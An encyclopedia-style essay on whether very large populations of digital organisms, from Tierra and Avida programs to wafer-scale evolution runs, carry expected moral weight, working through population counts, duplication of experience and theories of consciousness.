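# Expected moral weight of vast numbers of minimally sentient digital organisms

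## Digital organisms and the argument from expected value

A digital organism is a program, or a creature simulated by a program, that reproduces with variation and is subject to selection inside a computer. Biologists use digital organisms to watch evolution happen with a record of every ancestor, which fossils don't provide. Engineers use the same principle to evolve designs and control programs. Such methods are called evolutionary computation. A researcher starts with a population of candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, discards the worse ones, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. Artificial life is a related field that tries to build lifelike systems, in software and other media.

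Experiments with digital organisms delete the less successful programs as part of the method, and a few philosophers have asked whether these experiments could hurt anyone. They argue that the populations are so large that even a tiny probability of harm to each program can add up to a large expected harm. This argument does not require evidence that the programs feel anything, and few people think that they do.

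### Three examples

The simplest case is a program that copies itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory he seeded with one 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Within a few million executed instructions, Tierra typically also contained 45-instruction programs, which Ray called parasites, that had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead.

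Most researchers who work with self-copying programs now use Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993. Its main novelty was to reward programs with extra processing time for doing calculations (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started Avida populations from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but do no logic. The hardest task was to compare two 32-bit strings and mark every position where they agree, and a program that managed it ran 32 times faster. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved the ability. Nobody wrote that routine into them, which is partly why people wonder what else programs might evolve.

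The "organism" in a genetic algorithm is much more inert. It is usually a string of 0s and 1s that encodes a candidate solution to a problem, and a formula scores its fitness. In a standard toy problem, analysed in *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017), the score is the number of 1s. The surrounding software copies, changes and scores the strings, which do nothing themselves. Because of this difference, Ray refused to count such data structures as living, and Lenski and colleagues likewise reserve the term "digital organism" for programs that replicate themselves. The wider sense used here includes the strings because the moral argument depends on the size of the total, and excluding them would need justification.

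The third example is a simulated body with an evolved neural controller. A neural network is a set of simple connected units that turns input numbers into output numbers, and the strengths of the connections determine the output. Neuroevolution tries many sets of connection strengths and keeps the best. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik 2014) cites a project by Rogier Koppejan and Shimon Whiteson that used neuroevolution to fly a simulated helicopter. The score fell slightly when the helicopter drifted from its target position and sharply when it crashed. A simulated animal can be controlled the same way, by a network that takes the state of its limbs as input and moves its joints. Such a creature has at least rudimentary senses, nerves and a body.

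### One life in Tierra

A life in Tierra begins when the mother program executes the "divide" instruction, which gives the daughter its own simulated processor. The daughter searches memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and requests a free block of that size. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once.

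Variation comes from copying errors. Ray set the simulator to flip about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in twelve to one in thirty daughters of an 80-instruction program carries a copying error. The simulator also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate. Many changes break the program, and a few make it copy faster.

Programs in Tierra take turns on the processor and share a memory of 60,000 instructions. There is no scoring step, and programs that copy themselves quickly and cleanly leave more descendants. When memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts to remove programs from the top of a queue, which new programs join at the bottom. A program that executes a faulty instruction usually moves up a place, so badly broken programs tend to die early, though age brings every program closer to the top. A program that dies loses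 its reserved memory and its turn on the processor, but its code stays in place until another program writes over it. Once memory has filled, most programs at first reproduce only once before the reaper removes them.

Avida handles death differently. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes a default set-up in which programs sit on a grid and each new one lands at random in one of the eight cells around its parent, replacing any program there. A program can also die of sterility if it executes 20 times its genome's length in instructions without dividing successfully, according to *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016).

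A bit string has hardly any life to describe, because it sits in storage between its creation and its deletion. The genetic algorithm in *Digging Deeper* (2023) keeps a population of 100 strings. At each step it draws three at random, deletes the one with the lowest score, and builds a replacement with some bits from each of the other two. It alters the replacement with a probability of one half before adding it to the population.

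These details matter because the argument is about suffering and does not treat deletion as a harm in itself. The reaper does no harm if being a Tierran program feels like nothing. If it feels like something, any harm would occur during the few hundred or few thousand instructions the program executes while it runs, since a stored string executes none.

### Some definitions

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and valence is that goodness or badness for the one who has the experience. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) adopts a hedonist theory in which pleasure is conscious experience with positive valence and pain is conscious experience with negative valence. A digital organism's low fitness score is a number, not a negative valence, and whether any feeling accompanies it is disputed.

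A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it possible but very unlikely that an Avida program feels anything might have a credence of one in a million.

Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts compared with that of a reference being, usually a human, assuming the being is sentient. A being has moral weight only if its suffering is bad in itself, apart from its effects on others. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) call this condition intrinsic moral considerability in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*. Expected moral weight averages over uncertainty about whether the being can feel and how much.

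The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sebo's example is a stranger who asks for $10 today and promises $20 tomorrow. At a credence of 0.4 that the stranger will pay, the expected return is 0.4 × $20 = $8, less than the $10 stake. The offer breaks even only at a credence of 0.5.

The same calculation works for suffering. Suppose a researcher gives a credence of 0.01 to the claim that programs of a certain type are sentient, and that if they are, a run of 1,000 of them contains 1,000 units of suffering. The expected suffering is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. Since the programs are all of one type, probably either all of them suffer or none does. The 10 units are the average of those two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is, and don't mean that about ten of the programs suffer.

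### The argument and its formula

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers run billions of digital organisms.
2. The probability that these organisms are sentient is not zero.
3. If they are sentient, some of them suffer, and their suffering has some moral weight.
4. Harms add up across individuals, so that many small harms can amount to a large one.
5. Uncertain outcomes count in proportion to their probability.
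6. So the expected suffering of digital organisms is large.
7. So research practice should change.

Premises 1 to 3 supply four quantities, and premises 4 and 5 are what allow anyone to multiply them:

E = N × p × s × w

Here N is the number of organisms, p is the probability that they are sentient, s is the net suffering of an average organism if it is sentient, and w is its moral weight. Suffering is net because sentient programs might also enjoy things, and if enjoyment predominated, s would be negative and the argument would support running more of them. If s is measured on the organism's own scale, from its best possible state to its worst, then w converts it into the units of the reference being, but if s is in human units, it already reflects the small size of a simple creature's feelings, and a w that discounts for this counts it twice.

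Premise 2 is easy to grant, but it supports the argument much less than it seems to. Suppose there are a billion organisms, and s and w are both 1, which very generously assumes that each organism, if sentient, suffers a full unit on the human scale. E is then 1,000 units if p is one in a million, but only a thousandth of a unit if p is one in a trillion, and both probabilities are above zero. E is also a thousandth of a unit if p and w are each one in a million. Someone could therefore accept the first five statements and still find that the expected suffering of all the digital organisms ever run is less than that of one person with a headache. The step to 6 needs actual numbers, and only premise 1 contains any.

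Multiplying averages creates a problem that is easier to miss. Bit strings take little computation, so there are probably far more of them than there are simulated animals with neural controllers, but the animals are likelier to be sentient. Anyone who multiplies the number of strings (N) by the animals' probability of sentience (p) will get a total that applies to neither. It is safer to calculate N × p × s × w for each kind of organism and add the results. Most of the organisms may then contribute almost nothing to the total.

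The last step, from 6 to 7, requires a judgment about whether E, even if large, outweighs the value of the research and the cost of doing it another way. That judgment also depends on whether researchers know how to improve the lives of such organisms. Sebo makes a similar point about insects, that people may have no duty to help animals they have no idea how to help.

### Where the argument comes from

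The three works that did most to shape the argument contribute different pieces of it, and only the earliest is mainly about evolved creatures.

*A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* (Thiel, Bergmann and Grey, 2003) responds to a list of open problems drawn up by Mark Bedau and other artificial life researchers. The list included the task of establishing ethical principles, and one concern under that heading was the responsible treatment of new life forms. Thiel and colleagues asked whether people ought to refrain from creating beings that can suffer, in worlds where some suffering is to be expected. They observed that laboratories follow strict rules for mice and show no concern for bacteria, and asked where digital creatures belong on that scale. They also noted that scientists are expected to use models instead of animals when they can, but that a model might one day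 become complex enough to need protection itself. If good reasons emerged for taking such creatures' interests seriously, ethics committees might have to review some projects. They accepted that there may be no compelling reason yet, in which case ethicists should keep a "watching brief". The paper does not calculate expected value or base its argument on how many digital organisms there might be.

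Tomasik argued that reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties, already had "a very small but nonzero degree of ethical importance" in 2014. Tomasik spends most of the paper arguing that sentience comes in degrees and that simple programs have a little of it. The expected-value argument comes near the end and is meant for readers who think that a thing is either sentient or not. Tomasik argues that they should still allow some chance that such programs are conscious, and that this probability can replace the degree of sentience in weighing the programs' importance. Evolved programs come up only as neuroevolution, one of several ways to produce such an agent. Tomasik did not think the matter urgent, and roughly guessed that the algorithms on a graduate student's laptop matter about as much as one insect.

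Sebo's paper is about insects, microbes and AI systems, and it assumes classical utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least pain in total. Nobody can inspect another mind directly, and theories of consciousness disagree about which beings have one, so Sebo holds that even microbes should not be given a zero probability of sentience. A large enough population of them can then outweigh beings who are almost certainly sentient, a result Sebo calls Pascal's bugging. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory and may be able to avoid some of it in practice. The paper does not discuss evolved digital organisms. Unlike microbes, they exist only because somebody runs them, so reducing their number is easy.

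Witkowski and Schwitzgebel brought the question back to the artificial life community, arguing that people who create artificial life may have special obligations to it, like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child. Such obligations would not depend on there being billions of creatures. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, treat Sebo's reasoning as a conditional claim that humanity loses its priority if certain ethical principles are correct. They accept the conditional, but point out that a person who finds the conclusion absurd enough may take it as grounds for giving up the principles.

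## How many digital organisms are run, and what counts as one

One well-known study is enough to establish the first premise, that researchers run billions of digital organisms. How far the total exceeds a few billion depends on whether one counts lives, organisms alive at once, executed instructions or stretches of time. These counts differ greatly, and it is not always clear where one organism ends and the next begins.

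### Lives and instructions in one Avida study

Lenski and colleagues kept each of their Avida populations at 3,600 programs for 100,000 updates. An update is an arbitrary unit of time in which the average program executes 30 instructions. Each place in the population therefore got an average of 100,000 × 30 = 3 million instructions, and the population executed 3,600 × 3 million = 10.8 billion. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to produce an offspring. At that pace, 3 million instructions are enough for 15,873 generations, or about 57 million lives across the 3,600 places.

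The study had 460 populations. Fifty could earn rewards for all nine logic tasks. Another 360 lived under 36 slightly less generous reward schemes, with ten populations in each. The last 50 were rewarded only for the hardest task, which none of them performed. In total, roughly 26 billion organisms lived and executed roughly 5 trillion instructions.

The figure for instructions is reliable because the software fixed the average per program. The figure for lives is less certain because it assumes that programs kept reproducing at the ancestor's pace, but their genomes changed length and some copied themselves more efficiently than others. The number of new genotypes provides a rough check. About one in five of the ancestor's offspring carried a mutation, so 57 million births should produce 11 or 12 million new genotypes. Lenski's team counted an average of 12.2 million in the populations with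 full rewards. The average was 21.5 million in those rewarded only for the hardest task, because these programs evolved shorter genomes and reproduced faster, so they probably had about twice as many births.

Older and more ordinary experiments are much smaller. Tierra's memory, when 80% full, holds about 600 copies of its 80-instruction ancestor. Each copy takes more than 800 instructions to make, so a million executed instructions yield at most about 1,200 births. A genetic algorithm that keeps 100 strings and replaces them all 500 times produces 50,000 new ones, which a laptop can do quickly.

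### Larger runs of simpler organisms

The largest recent runs use the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single AI chip with about 850,000 small processors. Each processor holds its own small population and sends a few migrants to its neighbours. In the first of these papers, *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024) put 32 organisms on each of 562,500 processors, 18 million in all, and ran them for a million generations in just under a minute, which makes 18 trillion births. They also mention quintillions of births a day, but their measured speeds work out to about 40 quadrillion a day for the full chip.

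Populations have since grown. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs under different mutation rules, each with 190.8 million organisms over 5 million generations. Each run took 24 minutes and produced 954 trillion births. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) reports 226.1 million organisms over the same number of generations in about ten minutes, or 1.1 quadrillion births.

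The organisms in these runs are very simple. In Singhvi's version, the genome is one number, which is also the organism's fitness, plus 64 one-bit markers that let researchers reconstruct ancestry afterwards. To fill each place in the next generation, the software draws two organisms from those on the same processor. One time in ten it copies the fitter of the two, and otherwise it picks between them at random. It then changes the copied number with a probability of 30%. The organism executes no code, and is closer to a bit string in a genetic algorithm than to an Avida program. It is simpler than most such bit strings because its fitness doesn't have to be computed. Moreno and colleagues call it a "dummy agent model", which was enough for testing methods of tracking ancestry on such a chip.

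| Run | Alive at once | Lives | Instructions executed by the organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small genetic algorithm | 100 | 50,000 | 0 |
| One Avida population, 2003 | 3,600 | 57 million | 10.8 billion |
| Whole Avida study, 2003 | up to 230,000 | 26 billion | 5 trillion |
| Wafer-scale run, 2024 | 18 million | 18 trillion | 0 |
| Wafer-scale run, 2025 | 190.8 million | 954 trillion | 0 |
| Wafer-scale run, 2026 | 226.1 million | 1.1 quadrillion | 0 |

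The third row's figure for organisms alive at once assumes that each of the 64 processors in Lenski's cluster ran one population at a time. The 2026 run had about 43,000 times as many lives as the whole Avida study and about 1,000 times as many organisms alive at once. Its size is zero if only the instructions that organisms execute themselves count, because its organisms execute none.

### Measuring time

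Another possible unit is time, which can be measured in several ways. The 2026 run had about 8,750 generations a second, so a life lasted roughly a tenth of a millisecond of clock time. If 226.1 million organisms were alive throughout, the run's quadrillion lives added up to a little over 4,000 years, or about 50 human lifetimes.

Avida shows a second difficulty, which is how to measure the length of a digital organism's life. According to Moreno and colleagues, a single processor can take 10,000 Avida programs through about 20,000 generations a day. That is some 200 million births, similar to the daily number in a flask of bacteria in Lenski's long-running laboratory experiment. Each generation lasts about 4.3 seconds, but the programs take turns on the processor, so each runs for only about 0.43 milliseconds and sits in memory the rest of the time. If a program can feel only while it is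 running, the shorter figure is the relevant one.

A simulated animal has a third kind of time, the time that passes in its simulated world. If a researcher evolves a population of 100 walking creatures for 500 generations and tests each creature for ten simulated seconds, the total is 500,000 simulated seconds, or just under six days, however fast the computer runs. Avida programs and bit strings have no simulated time of this kind. Even for beings that certainly feel, philosophers disagree about whether an experience's objective length or its felt length matters. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists this question as open.

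In principle, the choice of unit doesn't change the expected suffering. In the formula E = N × p × s × w, N can be a number of lives if s is the suffering in an average life, or a number of seconds if s is the suffering in an average second. But nobody knows s for any unit, so people guess it, and thinking in lives makes it easy to guess too high. Someone who pictures a mildly unpleasant day and multiplies it by a quadrillion assumes that each wafer-scale organism had nearly a billion times longer to suffer than it did.

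### Copies and replays

Most births in an Avida population produce exact copies of the parent. Each of Lenski's runs began with 3,600 identical programs going through the same routine. If that routine felt like something, it is unclear whether the 3,600 copies had 3,600 experiences or one.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers whether two human brains in exactly the same state, down to the atoms, have one experience or two. Duplication is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel the same, and Unification is the thesis that there is only one. Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, there would be no reason, at least as far as pain is concerned, to avoid copying a brain in agony, because the copy would add no pain. If the universe is also infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible state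 of a human brain already exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any new pain or pleasure.

Another argument against Unification is that it would make measurements poor evidence. In a sufficiently large universe, some observers will misread any given measurement, and a reading is good evidence only because these observers are a small minority. Unification counts each possible experience once, however often it occurs, so misreadings would no longer be rare. The only defender of Unification Bostrom could find was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains exchanging matter piece by piece until they had changed places. Zuboff concluded that because the owner of one brain doesn't move at any step, the owner must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say is on which side.

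The case for Duplication, which counts every copy, seems strong. The choice between Duplication and Unification also changes the total a good deal, more so for simple organisms than for complex ones. In Avida, counting genotypes instead of births would cut 57 million to about 12 million, a factor of five. That factor is approximate, because two programs with the same genome can read different numbers from their surroundings and so behave differently. The effect is much larger in the wafer-scale runs. The 2024 version stored fitness in 32 bits, which allow at most 4.3 billion values. If the 2026 organisms used the same format, and if ancestry markers make no difference to what an organism is like, then a quadrillion lives contained at most 4.3 billion distinct organisms, and Unification would shrink the count by a factor of at least 260,000.

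The same question applies to replays of a whole experiment. Evolution software gets its randomness from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so repeating a run with the same seed on ordinary hardware reproduces every birth and death in the same order. A replay doubles the number of lives on Duplication but adds none on Unification. Lenski's team gave each population evolving under the same rewards a different seed, so those runs did not repeat one another. The wafer-scale runs can't be replayed exactly, because the processors don't keep in step and messages between them arrive at unpredictable times, so a second run counts as new on either view.

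### When one becomes two

Bostrom then asks at what point one experience becomes two. He supposes that a sufficiently powerful computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines such a computer made of copper wire. He draws an imaginary plane along the middle of every wire, so that half the current runs above it and half below, then slides a sheet of insulation into the plane and pulls the two halves apart. This leaves two computers running the same program and, according to Duplication, two experiences.

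Drawing an imaginary plane can't change anything, and the halves already work independently by the time they move apart, so one mind must become two when the insulation goes in. No current was crossing the plane before then, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed around the block through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, so one half could now receive different inputs and behave differently from the other. On this account, two minds are separate if each could have run differently while the other stayed the same.

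Bostrom also describes two ways to add the insulation gradually. In the first, each basic component has a duplicate, but the paired wires rejoin before the next component. This adds no experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have one. As the separate stretches grow longer, one eventually becomes large enough that it would have an experience by itself, and part of the experience then exists twice. In the second, a thin film goes in everywhere at once and slowly thickens. Bostrom treats the film as a random device that lets a signal through with probability P. There is one computer when P is 1 and two when P is 0. Bostrom concludes that for values in between, the number of identical experiences is not always a whole number.

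Digital organisms rarely raise the fractional cases. The closest case is hardware that performs an operation twice to catch errors, but Bostrom would not count duplicated single operations. Bostrom's test is more useful for organisms that share a processor. Avida's programs take turns, so at most a few are running on the hardware at any instant. But one program can read a different number or make a copying error without affecting its neighbour, except through competition. By this standard, they are as separate as two programs on two machines, and a population with 3,600 places holds 3,600 organisms.

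Tierra's parasites are harder to classify because part of the code each one runs lies inside its neighbour's body. Counting bodies and counting simulated processors both give two organisms, but the copying would belong to a different organism under each method.

Finally, one could count each whole run as one organism. To the operating system, an Avida run is one program and the creatures are its data. Someone who thinks that feeling requires learning might also look for it in the population, which adapts to its surroundings over thousands of generations, whereas a single program in Lenski's study mostly repeats a fixed routine. Counting runs would make N 460 for the entire study.

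The two levels are not mutually exclusive. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik cites the philosophers' example of a "China brain", in which the citizens of China imitate a brain's nerve cells by telephoning one another. If such a system could be conscious, there would be one mind in addition to a billion others, and it might be content while they were exhausted. Tomasik finds no principled limit to such divisions. A programmer can write two tasks as separate routines or interleave their code, and a compiler, which translates code for the machine, can merge a routine into the code that uses it. Anything that takes inputs and produces outputs could count, including the left half of a person's body.

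Tomasik suggests that for someone who cares about very simple processes, total computation might be a better guide than how kindly a civilisation treats its more complex minds. Measuring computation avoids having to decide where one organism ends, but it also includes work that has nothing to do with any organism. When Moreno and colleagues removed the ancestry markers from their organisms in an emulation of the wafer-scale chip, the simulation went from 24,000 to about 47,000 generations a second, so about half of the computation had been record-keeping.

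### How a 2026 estimate counts minds

The most developed attempt to count possible minds in computers deals with systems much more capable than digital organisms. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many AI systems will soon have traits that make them natural candidates for moral concern. These traits are stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to act in a complex environment, an ability to learn and develop, and general intelligence, though a system need not have all of them. Shiller judges the traits by appearance and leaves open whether the systems feel anything.

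Shiller separates four questions about digital minds: how many individuals there are, how much computation is involved, how much welfare is at stake, and how society is affected. The report mostly counts individuals, and defines them by their place in someone's social or economic life. One model running on one set of chips as a virtual friend to each of a hundred people therefore counts as a hundred individuals. The report uses two methods, one based on likely demand and the other on how many minds the available chips could support. It estimates hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

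Counting by social role doesn't carry over to digital organisms, since nobody has a relationship with an Avida program. Shiller's scoring of minds doesn't carry over either. It gives a system 1, 2 or 3 points on each of five traits, then squares the total and divides by 225, the square of the highest possible total, to get a degree of mindedness. A system with the lowest mark on every trait still rates 25/225, or 11%. At that rate, the 2026 wafer-scale run would be equivalent to more than 100 trillion full minds. Shiller uses the score to compare systems that already have some claim to be minds, and the scale has no zero for systems without one.

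The separation of units and a warning about averages both carry over to digital organisms. Shiller finds that unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers, such as large simulations full of minded participants, account for most of the expected total but hardly affect the median. The same would probably be true of a forecast of digital organisms, because a few very large runs already contain far more lives than thousands of ordinary ones. The comparison with Shiller's figures again depends on the unit. The 2026 run had 226 million organisms alive at once, about as many as the minds Shiller expects in the early 2030s, but its quadrillion lives are hundreds of thousands of times the few billion minds expected by 2050.

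### Fast, silent and simple

Large numbers alone are a reason for concern in only some kinds of software. In an essay about video-game characters on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that people limit the number of characters, because games mostly run when someone is playing, contain only a few sophisticated characters at once, and run at about a human pace. Tomasik thinks numbers alone are more likely to cause trouble in "some silent, bulk process run at blazing speeds" for some other purpose.

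Wafer-scale evolution fits this description well. It produces about 2 trillion births a second, which nobody watches, and researchers keep about one genome in a million. But the speed comes largely from how little each organism does. One of the chip's processors produces more than 2 million births a second, against roughly 2,300 for a processor running Avida. A machine does a limited amount of work per second, so a researcher who wants more organisms from it has to make them simpler. The 2026 run had 43,000 times as many lives as Lenski's study, so it contains more expected sentient lives only if one of its organisms, a stored number, is more than one 43,000th as likely to be sentient as one of Lenski's, a program that copies itself.

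## The probability that a digital organism feels anything

A quadrillion stored numbers may matter more or less than 26 billion self-copying programs, depending on how likely each kind is to feel anything. Any estimate of expected suffering needs that probability, which has to come from theories of consciousness that conflict even on whether chickens feel anything.

These theories mostly concern consciousness, meaning any experience at all. Sentience also requires that some of that experience feel good or bad, so an organism can't be more likely to be sentient than to be conscious.

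### Why the probability is above zero

Sebo argues that the probability is above zero because nobody has direct access to another mind and theories of consciousness conflict. According to higher-order theories, a being is conscious only if it represents its own mental states, which excludes most simple creatures. Panpsychism, the view that mind-like properties exist throughout nature, seems to exclude nothing. Sebo thinks the real test for ethics is a vast population whose members each have a chance of being conscious above, say, 0.000001%, or one in 100 million.

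In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin disagree about which theories of consciousness are plausible, but agree that the question is too open to rule out conscious individuals that run on inorganic computers. Some theories make such minds impossible, others allow them, and many don't address the question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, see no sign of a coming consensus.

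The fact that nobody can rule out feeling in a digital organism doesn't support any particular probability. It is as consistent with one in a trillion trillion as with one in a thousand. Sebo's figure of one in 100 million is an example, not an estimate. We also have no direct access to what a dog, an Avida program or a stone feels, if anything, so that lack of access can't make any of them more likely to feel than the others.

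The disagreement among theories is more useful, because a theory has different consequences for different creatures. How much it helps depends on how much credence the permissive theories deserve and whether they apply to digital organisms.

### What the theories imply

Two good test cases are the Tierran ancestor, an 80-instruction program that only copies itself, and a small evolved neural network of perhaps 20 units that controls a simulated animal.

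According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work in parallel and compete, and the winner's content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to the rest. Tomasik points out that ordinary software meets a loose version of this, because a routine can take inputs, process them, make the result available to the rest of the program and store it for later. The Tierran ancestor does roughly that whenever it leaves a number where later instructions can read it, but it executes one instruction at a time, so no processes compete. The controller's units do work in parallel, but each passes its output on and nothing selects a winner.

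Adding a selection step is easy. Tomasik describes a robot that senses light, temperature and its own energy level, and broadcasts whichever reading is furthest from its usual value. He considers this robot marginally sentient and accepts that most people wouldn't. Whether it counts as sentient depends heavily on how one interprets the theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) calls this the specificity problem. Scientists developed the theories almost entirely by studying humans and other mammals, and it is unclear which mammalian features are essential. Tomasik's remedy is to require many features at once, since a programmer can always build a trivial system that passes one test. Neither of the two organisms would meet many of these requirements.

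Higher-order theories are stricter, because they require a representation of a mental state, which presupposes that the program has one. The Tierran ancestor represents itself in a way when it finds its own beginning and end and calculates its length, but it is representing its body, not a mental state. Tomasik describes a program that imitates the requirement more closely, by checking a variable called "mood" and then printing "smile" or "cry", but he doesn't regard it as appreciably conscious. Some higher-order theorists deny consciousness to most animals, so on their view neither test case is conscious.

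Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback, in which later stages of processing act back on earlier ones. The Tierran copying routine is a loop, but it repeats the same steps on new data and refines nothing. If a controller's connections all run from input to output, the only feedback passes through the simulated body, as each movement changes the next set of limb positions. However, some neuroevolution methods vary the wiring as well as the connection strengths and can produce networks with internal feedback, so one controller could have the feedback the theory requires while another from the same experiment lacks it.

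Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, attributes consciousness to any system whose parts constrain one another as a whole. On this theory, even a single photodiode has a minimal amount. Tomasik infers that simple learning programs have more than a photodiode, since they process more information in a more connected way. But this inference depends on which version of the theory is used. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a version that applies to a program's abstract organisation from the more usual one, which applies to the physical causes inside the machine. A conventional computer's physical causal structure differs from that of the program it runs. On the physical version, any experience would therefore belong to the chip, which would work in much the same way whether it ran a digital organism or accounting software. A controller built as a physical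 circuit would need a separate assessment.

Biological views are the least favourable to digital organisms, and Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two forms of them. In one, what matters is a role that living bodies play: an organism regulates its internal state, senses its own condition and would cease to exist if it stopped. Tierran programs have a faint version of this, since the reaper tends to remove badly broken ones early. But a Tierran program does no work to stay in existence and cannot detect its place in the reaper's queue. A simulated animal that had to eat simulated food to refill an energy store would come closer to playing this role.

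In the other form, the material matters too. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated brain to a simulated stomach, which digests nothing. On this view, a simulated energy store is not a metabolism. Views that tie consciousness to a body's engagement with its surroundings raise the same difficulty for the controller, because the ground it walks on is a set of programmed parameters. Chandaria and colleagues think such parameters may not be enough, since they imitate physical resistance without its causal force.

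Tomasik finds the biological view the least plausible. He argues that a machine running the same algorithms as a human brain would report the same puzzlement about its own experience, and that the chemistry of neurons does not explain that puzzlement. This is a fair challenge to the view that chemistry alone makes a brain conscious. It is a weaker challenge to the view that a conscious being must maintain itself. The argument also concerns a machine that copies an entire brain, so it gives no support to the claim that an 80-instruction program feels anything.

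Panpsychism supports the case for digital organisms less than Sebo's use of it suggests. In its standard form, it attributes simple experiences to fundamental particles. A larger thing has an experience of its own only if its parts combine in the right way, and nobody has a good account of how they do. The particles in a computer would have their experiences whether or not Tierra was running, so the program matters only if it organises them in the right way. We would need one of the other theories to judge whether it does.

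Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, deny that experience has the special private quality that makes it seem so hard to explain. They still distinguish processes that give a creature the impression of such a quality from processes that don't. Their candidates for the first kind include attention, memory, self-monitoring and reporting, and the two test cases have almost none of these.

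Panpsychism and the physical version of integrated information theory attribute consciousness most widely, but they also imply that running digital organisms makes the least difference to what feelings exist. They therefore add little to the probability that an experiment creates feelings that would not otherwise exist, which is the probability that matters to a researcher deciding whether to run it.

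### A credence as a sum over theories

Someone who is unsure which theory is right can still calculate an overall credence. For each theory, multiply the credence that it is true by the probability that the organism is conscious if it is true, then add the products:

p = c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃ + …

Here c is the credence in a theory, and q is the probability that the organism feels anything if that theory is true. The credences must add up to 1. Chandaria and colleagues use a similar sum but replace individual theories with five levels of description, from outward behaviour down to the organism in its environment. They assume that facts about the system being assessed don't affect which level is right.

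The numbers below are illustrative and not based on evidence. The last row represents a very permissive view, that any goal-directed process feels something. The zeros refer to the experience a program would add to whatever the chip already has.

| Theories | Credence in them | Self-copying program | Evolved controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace and higher-order | 0.45 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
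| Recurrent processing | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Integrated information, physical version | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological and embodied | 0.349 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Any goal-directed process | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

The sum for the self-copying program is about one in 10,000, and 99% of it comes from the last row, the permissive view, to which this imaginary person gives a credence of only one in a thousand. The sum for the controller is about six in 10,000, with 83% from the last row. If the credence in the permissive view falls to one in a million, the program's total falls by a factor of almost 90, to about one in a million, and the controller's falls by a factor of about six. People can't reliably tell whether their own credence is one in a thousand or one in a million, yet that difference largely determines the estimate for the simplest organisms.

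The permissive view also applies to software outside evolutionary computation. Tomasik notes that if goal-directed agents count even when they don't learn, then so do database query optimisers, route planners and machine-translation systems. Someone who is concerned about Avida programs mainly because of this view should be similarly concerned about much other software.

If a self-copying program has a one in 10,000 probability of feeling anything, the 2026 wafer-scale run contains more expected sentient lives than the Avida study as long as each stored number's probability exceeds about one in 430 million. None of the theories in the table gives a reason to think that a stored number feels anything, but it is hard to be confident that its probability is below one in 430 million.

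Two recent models make this kind of calculation with real indicators, though not for digital organisms. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 views of consciousness and 206 indicators. It gives every system a starting probability of one in six, then updates on the evidence. Humans end at 0.85 and chickens at about 0.5, though the figure for chickens ranges from 0.2 to 0.82 across the individual views. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a fixed script, ends at 0.006 and scores no higher than 0.03 on any view.

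The figure for ELIZA is the closest thing to a published estimate for a very simple program, but it would be a mistake to use it for digital organisms. Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the absolute numbers, and they chose a starting probability of one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. The evidence divided the odds by about 33, which took the probability from one in six to 0.006. The same evidence would take someone who started at one in a million to about three in 100 million. A Tierran program might also score higher than ELIZA on the view that looks for analogies with living things, since it reproduces and evolves.

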